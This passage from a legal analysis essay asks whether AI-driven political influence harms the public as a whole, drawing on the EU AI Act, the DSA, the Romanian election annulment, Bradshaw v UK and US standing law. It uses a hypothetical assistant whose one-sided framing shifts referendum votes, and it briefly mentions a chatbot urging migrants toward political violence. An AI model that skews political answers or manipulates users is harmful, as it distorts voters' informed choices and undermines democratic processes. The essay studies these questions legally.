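The case probably fails on the condition about harm. The main kinds of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Broader harm to society can compound these, but it is not listed separately. The number of people affected and the cumulative effects of many actions help to make a harm significant. But under the guidelines, "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On this reading, 2.5 million trivial effects do not add up to a significant harm, so the adding-up claim fails in law even if it is right in ethics.

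The sheep farmer has a better case, because the ban protects "another person" as well as the user. If she loses the farm because of other people's distorted votes, she has suffered a serious financial harm without using the assistant. But she would need a plausible causal link from the order of some arguments, through ten million votes, to her bankruptcy. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

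Slightly shifting many people's opinions would therefore probably not break the ban, even if it decided a referendum. A chatbot that pushed discontented migrants towards political violence would much more clearly break it, and the guidelines give a similar example.

The rule on complaints is broader. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the national authority. The farmers' association could therefore complain even if none of its members had used the assistant, although it could only ask officials to act.

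The AI Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are *intended* to influence elections, referendums or voting behaviour. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, they will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. This category could cover a campaign's persuasion chatbot, but not a general assistant with an unintended political lean.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

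The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to describing harm to a public. According to the European Commission, the code is a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

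*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation partly as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations". It warns that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes. The definition doesn't require anyone to identify an injured voter, and it covers distorted beliefs even before anyone acts on them.

But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate campaign, so an accidental lean may not count. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The customs-union assistant is influential mainly because so many people use it, and any newspaper editor could copy its method of putting one side first and in livelier prose. The code treats a model's reach as a factor that can increase some risks, but not as enough by itself.

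Developers also set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, though they normally have to bring in independent evaluators. If a model contributes to a serious incident, its developer must tell the EU's AI Office about the harm and "the victim or affected group". The code sets reporting deadlines for various incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. It sets none specifically for a manipulated election, which would presumably have to count as a breach of those duties. The public may learn little about any of this, because developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

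### What large platforms owe to elections

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, and it puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year the systemic risks that arise from how their services work, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, such as changing a recommender system.

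To enforce these duties, the Commission only has to show that the platform did too little about a risk. It does not have to show that any voter changed her mind or that the wrong candidate won. The duties also cover unintended drift, so a very large platform whose feed filled up with posts against the customs union would have to look for the imbalance. But a service with 2.5 million users could reach a quarter of the voters in a small country and still fall far below the size threshold for these duties.

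The Commission's best-known election case under the DSA concerns TikTok and the Romanian presidential election of November 2024. On 5 December, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about risks to elections and civic discourse, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investigates TikTok following suspicions of interference in Romanian elections*. On 17 December, it opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok had failed to assess and reduce risks to the election (Fortune, 2024). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover, according to G4Media's *European Commission opens investigation into TikTok over Romania’s presidential elections*.

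The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such a case. Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026) shows that the investigation was still going on in February 2026, more than a year later. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, demanding "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings".

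The Commission has made more progress on matters that are easier to check. In May 2025 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's public archive of adverts broke the DSA, as Lacourt reports in *European Commission preliminarily findings* (2025). It has also issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design and, in July 2026, about minors' accounts. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over its advertising archive and its obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders need both advert archives and access to data to find out whether anyone is manipulating an election.

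Chatbots fit awkwardly into a law about platforms and search engines. A very large service that contains a chatbot, as X contains Grok, has to consider the chatbot's risks too. In March 2024 the Commission asked several such services, including Bing and Google Search, how they were reducing the risks of generative AI to elections. Its January 2026 investigation of Grok was mainly about sexualised fake images. A stand-alone assistant has these duties only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well over the threshold, and the Commission said it was considering designation.

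### Political advertising without the platforms

Since 10 October 2025, another EU regulation has required political adverts to carry labels naming who paid for them. Online political advertisers may target people only with data that those people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinions, or target anyone who is at least a year below voting age. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political adverts. Authorities can enforce these rules by proving that a label was missing or somebody misused data, without proving that an advert persuaded anyone.

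Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU instead of applying the rules, which both companies said created legal uncertainty. Parties can still post for free, but their reach now depends more on recommender systems and how many followers they already have. A new party with some money but no following has therefore lost a way to reach voters. Paid persuasion can also continue on a platform that bans political adverts. TikTok had banned them for years before the Romanian campaign spread there through influencers.

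The regulation applies to some messages that organisations produce in-house as well as to those that sponsors pay for, so it might cover the customs-union assistant if the company designed the assistant's answers to influence the referendum. It would almost certainly not cover answers that favoured one side by accident.

### Romania cancels a presidential election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right and pro-Russian candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 2.12 million votes, or 23%. Polls a few weeks earlier had put him at around 5%, and he declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Elena Lasconi came second with 1.77 million votes, about 2,700 more than the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

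The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the court unanimously annulled the election, partly because of those reports (Albert, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, 2024).

The reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, including some that had been almost inactive since 2016. One TikTok user had allegedly paid influencers $381,000 in a month to promote Georgescu. The reports also recorded more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and compared the online campaign with Russian operations in other countries.

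The court objected to how voters had reached their decisions and how the candidates had competed. It did not find that anyone had miscounted the votes. It held that a campaign that exploited platforms' algorithms had misinformed voters. Georgescu's videos had lacked the labels that electoral law required, which gave him an unfair advantage over his rivals. The court also thought his claim to have spent nothing was inconsistent with the evidence of paid promotion. It acted on its own initiative, under its constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections.

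On this reasoning, the victims were the electorate as a whole and the other candidates, and they were wronged mostly because the process was unfair. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. If the people it persuaded would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have needed to win Georgescu about 350,000 votes, or one in six of his total, to put him into the second round. Far fewer votes would have been enough to change his opponent, since only 2,700 separated Lasconi from Ciolacu.

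Critics first attacked the evidence. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, said the documents offered "no concrete evidence of Russian interference", according to Brussels Signal's *Council of Europe legal body casts doubt on Romanian election annulment* (2025). The Romanian investigative site Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, which supported a rival candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him. If the report is right, part of the supposed foreign operation was a domestic campaign that backfired.

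Other critics objected to the procedure. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a report on annulling elections in January 2025. The Commission's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) says that the report answered a general question and did not examine the facts of the Romanian case. But several of its recommendations were awkward for the Romanian court. The Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* says that annulment should be a last resort and that courts should seldom annul elections on their own initiative. Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025) reports that a court should also not rely solely on classified information and should clearly set out the violations and the evidence.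 The Romanian human rights organisation APADOR-CH concluded that the annulment had breached several of the Commission's standards, including that people should be able to challenge such decisions in court (APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*).

The Venice Commission did not want to rule out annulment, because fraud is always possible, but it was concerned that voters have to trust "that their vote is final". JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes its warning that cancelling elections could breed mistrust and reduce turnout. European election guidelines allow annulment where irregularities *may* have affected the outcome. A court can apply that test fairly easily to 5,000 forged ballots in a close race, but it can hardly apply it to a popular hashtag.

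The evidence seems strong enough to justify investigating the campaign's finances, but much weaker as proof that the campaign decided the result or that Russia ran it. The annulment also discarded 2.12 million votes for Georgescu, including those of people who had never used TikTok. The authorities barred him from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

### *Bradshaw* and the duty to protect voters

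Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. The right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers elections to a legislature, so it did not apply to his complaint about a presidential election, as De Naeyer explains in *The Bradshaw Show* (2026). In July 2025 the court ruled on what the same right requires when a foreign state tries to influence voters.

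Three British members of Parliament, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, complained that their government had neither investigated credible reports of Russian interference nor protected voters against it. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states can have a duty to protect voters when there is a real risk that a hostile state will impair the "very essence" of their right to choose their legislature freely. That right covers the circulation of political information before an election as well as an honest count. States do not have to investigate every claim of interference, but a flagrant failure to look into credible reports could breach the right if it left a state unable to protect its voters.

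Although the judges thought the effect of influence campaigns on voters and election results was hard to assess, they did not want states to wait for proof. But there was no clear consensus about which measures against disinformation work, and governments could misuse them to silence critics. The court therefore gave states wide discretion. After two parliamentary inquiries, the United Kingdom had restricted foreign spending on campaigns, made foreign interference a crime and begun regulating online services. The court unanimously found no violation, and in December 2025 it refused to send the case to its Grand Chamber.

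The British government also argued that the three politicians were not victims and were really suing on behalf of the general public, which the Convention does not allow. The court replied that anyone entitled to vote or stand could in principle be a victim of a state's failure to protect its elections, but would need convincing evidence that interference was likely to impair the very essence of the right. Since that depended partly on how good the country's defences were, the court examined the defences first. It found them adequate, so it never decided whether the three were victims. De Naeyer thinks this may let other representatives bring claims to defend the electorate's collective right to well-informed elections.

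In a separate opinion, Judge András Jakab compared voters with people under secret surveillance, who usually cannot find out what was done to them. He argued that if courts demand more proof of harm from voters, they strengthen the case for an independent duty on the state to investigate. The 25,000 users of the customs-union assistant who changed sides face the same difficulty, since none of them knows that its lean was the reason.

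*Bradshaw* would not help those users much, because a referendum does not choose a legislature, the company is not a hostile state, and a human rights claim would be against their own government.

### American law and grievances that everyone shares

American federal law bars most foreigners from spending money to influence elections for public office. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban because foreign citizens have no constitutional right to take part in American self-government. This resembles Ohlin's view that foreign interference breaks a people's rules about membership. Officials have to prove who paid and for what, but not that the money changed any votes. However, the court read the ban as allowing foreigners to pay for issue adverts that do not urge a vote for or against a candidate. The Federal Election Commission has also treated the ban as not covering referendums,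 although some states have their own laws on this.

Disclosure rules require many paid political adverts to name their sponsors, and people who do political work for foreign governments generally have to register. An assistant's ordinary answers are not paid adverts, so these rules do not cover them. The First Amendment makes broader laws difficult.

A voter would first need *standing* to sue over the assistant in federal court. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), she must have suffered a concrete, personal injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling in her favour would be likely to remedy. In *Lance v. Coffman* (2007), four Colorado voters complained that a court had drawn the state's congressional districts, a job they thought the US Constitution gave to the legislature. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had no more at stake than any other citizen.

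This doctrine exists partly to keep judges from supervising the government at the request of anyone who dislikes a policy. People who share a grievance with everyone else can take it to their representatives or vote for new ones. This reasoning is usually sensible but less convincing when the grievance is that somebody has interfered with how people vote.

A widespread injury can still give people standing to sue if each person suffers it concretely. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over the regulator's refusal to treat a lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have had to disclose its finances. The voters had standing because they lacked information they believed the law entitled them to, even though many other voters lacked it too. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Court let a congressman challenge the rules for counting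 late postal ballots, because candidates have their own stake in how officials count the votes. A referendum has no candidates to bring such a case. But if Congress gave every voter a right to see an assistant's political tests, *Akins* might allow a voter to sue for the tests, though not for a new referendum.

### Who can complain for the public

| Rule | Whom it protects | What somebody has to show | Who can act |
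|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Individuals and groups of them | Impaired decisions and significant harm | Authorities, after a complaint or on their own initiative |
| Code of practice | Large populations, among others | That a developer handled the risk badly | Mainly the AI Office |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Civic discourse and elections, among others | That a platform did too little about a risk | Mainly the Commission |
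| Romanian annulment | The electorate and rival candidates | Serious breaches of electoral rules | The Constitutional Court |
| Right to free elections (*Bradshaw*) | Voters and candidates in legislative elections | A threat to the very essence of the right, and a state that failed to respond | A voter with strong evidence, against the state |
| US federal courts | The person who sues | A concrete injury of her own | That person |

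The rules that recognise harm to the public as a whole mostly leave the response to officials. When citizens can sue, they usually have to show that they were personally affected. So if the customs-union assistant wronged the demos, a regulator might treat the wrong as a risk to manage, but the demos could not bring a claim.

This matters little if the real problem is the concentration of power in one company, because regulators are better placed than courts to change that. It matters more if the collective-victim claim is right, because the injured party then depends on officials to notice the injury and act on it. Those officials may answer to a government that wanted the customs union and welcomes the result.

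But letting every voter sue would cause problems. The losing side could go to court after every close vote, and judges would have to estimate effects that researchers can barely measure in studies with thousands of participants. In Romania, even a court with access to intelligence reports could not show how many votes the campaign had changed.

Under EU law, approved organisations can ask a court to stop breaches of the AI Act or the DSA that harm consumers' collective interests, without identifying each person harmed. They could act for the assistant's users, but not for a sheep farmer who never used it and whose complaint is about a vote. A legislature could give organisations of voters a similar right, limited to making a company disclose its political tests or stop a manipulative practice. Such a case could not overturn the result of a vote, so the losing side would have less reason to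 bring a hopeless one.
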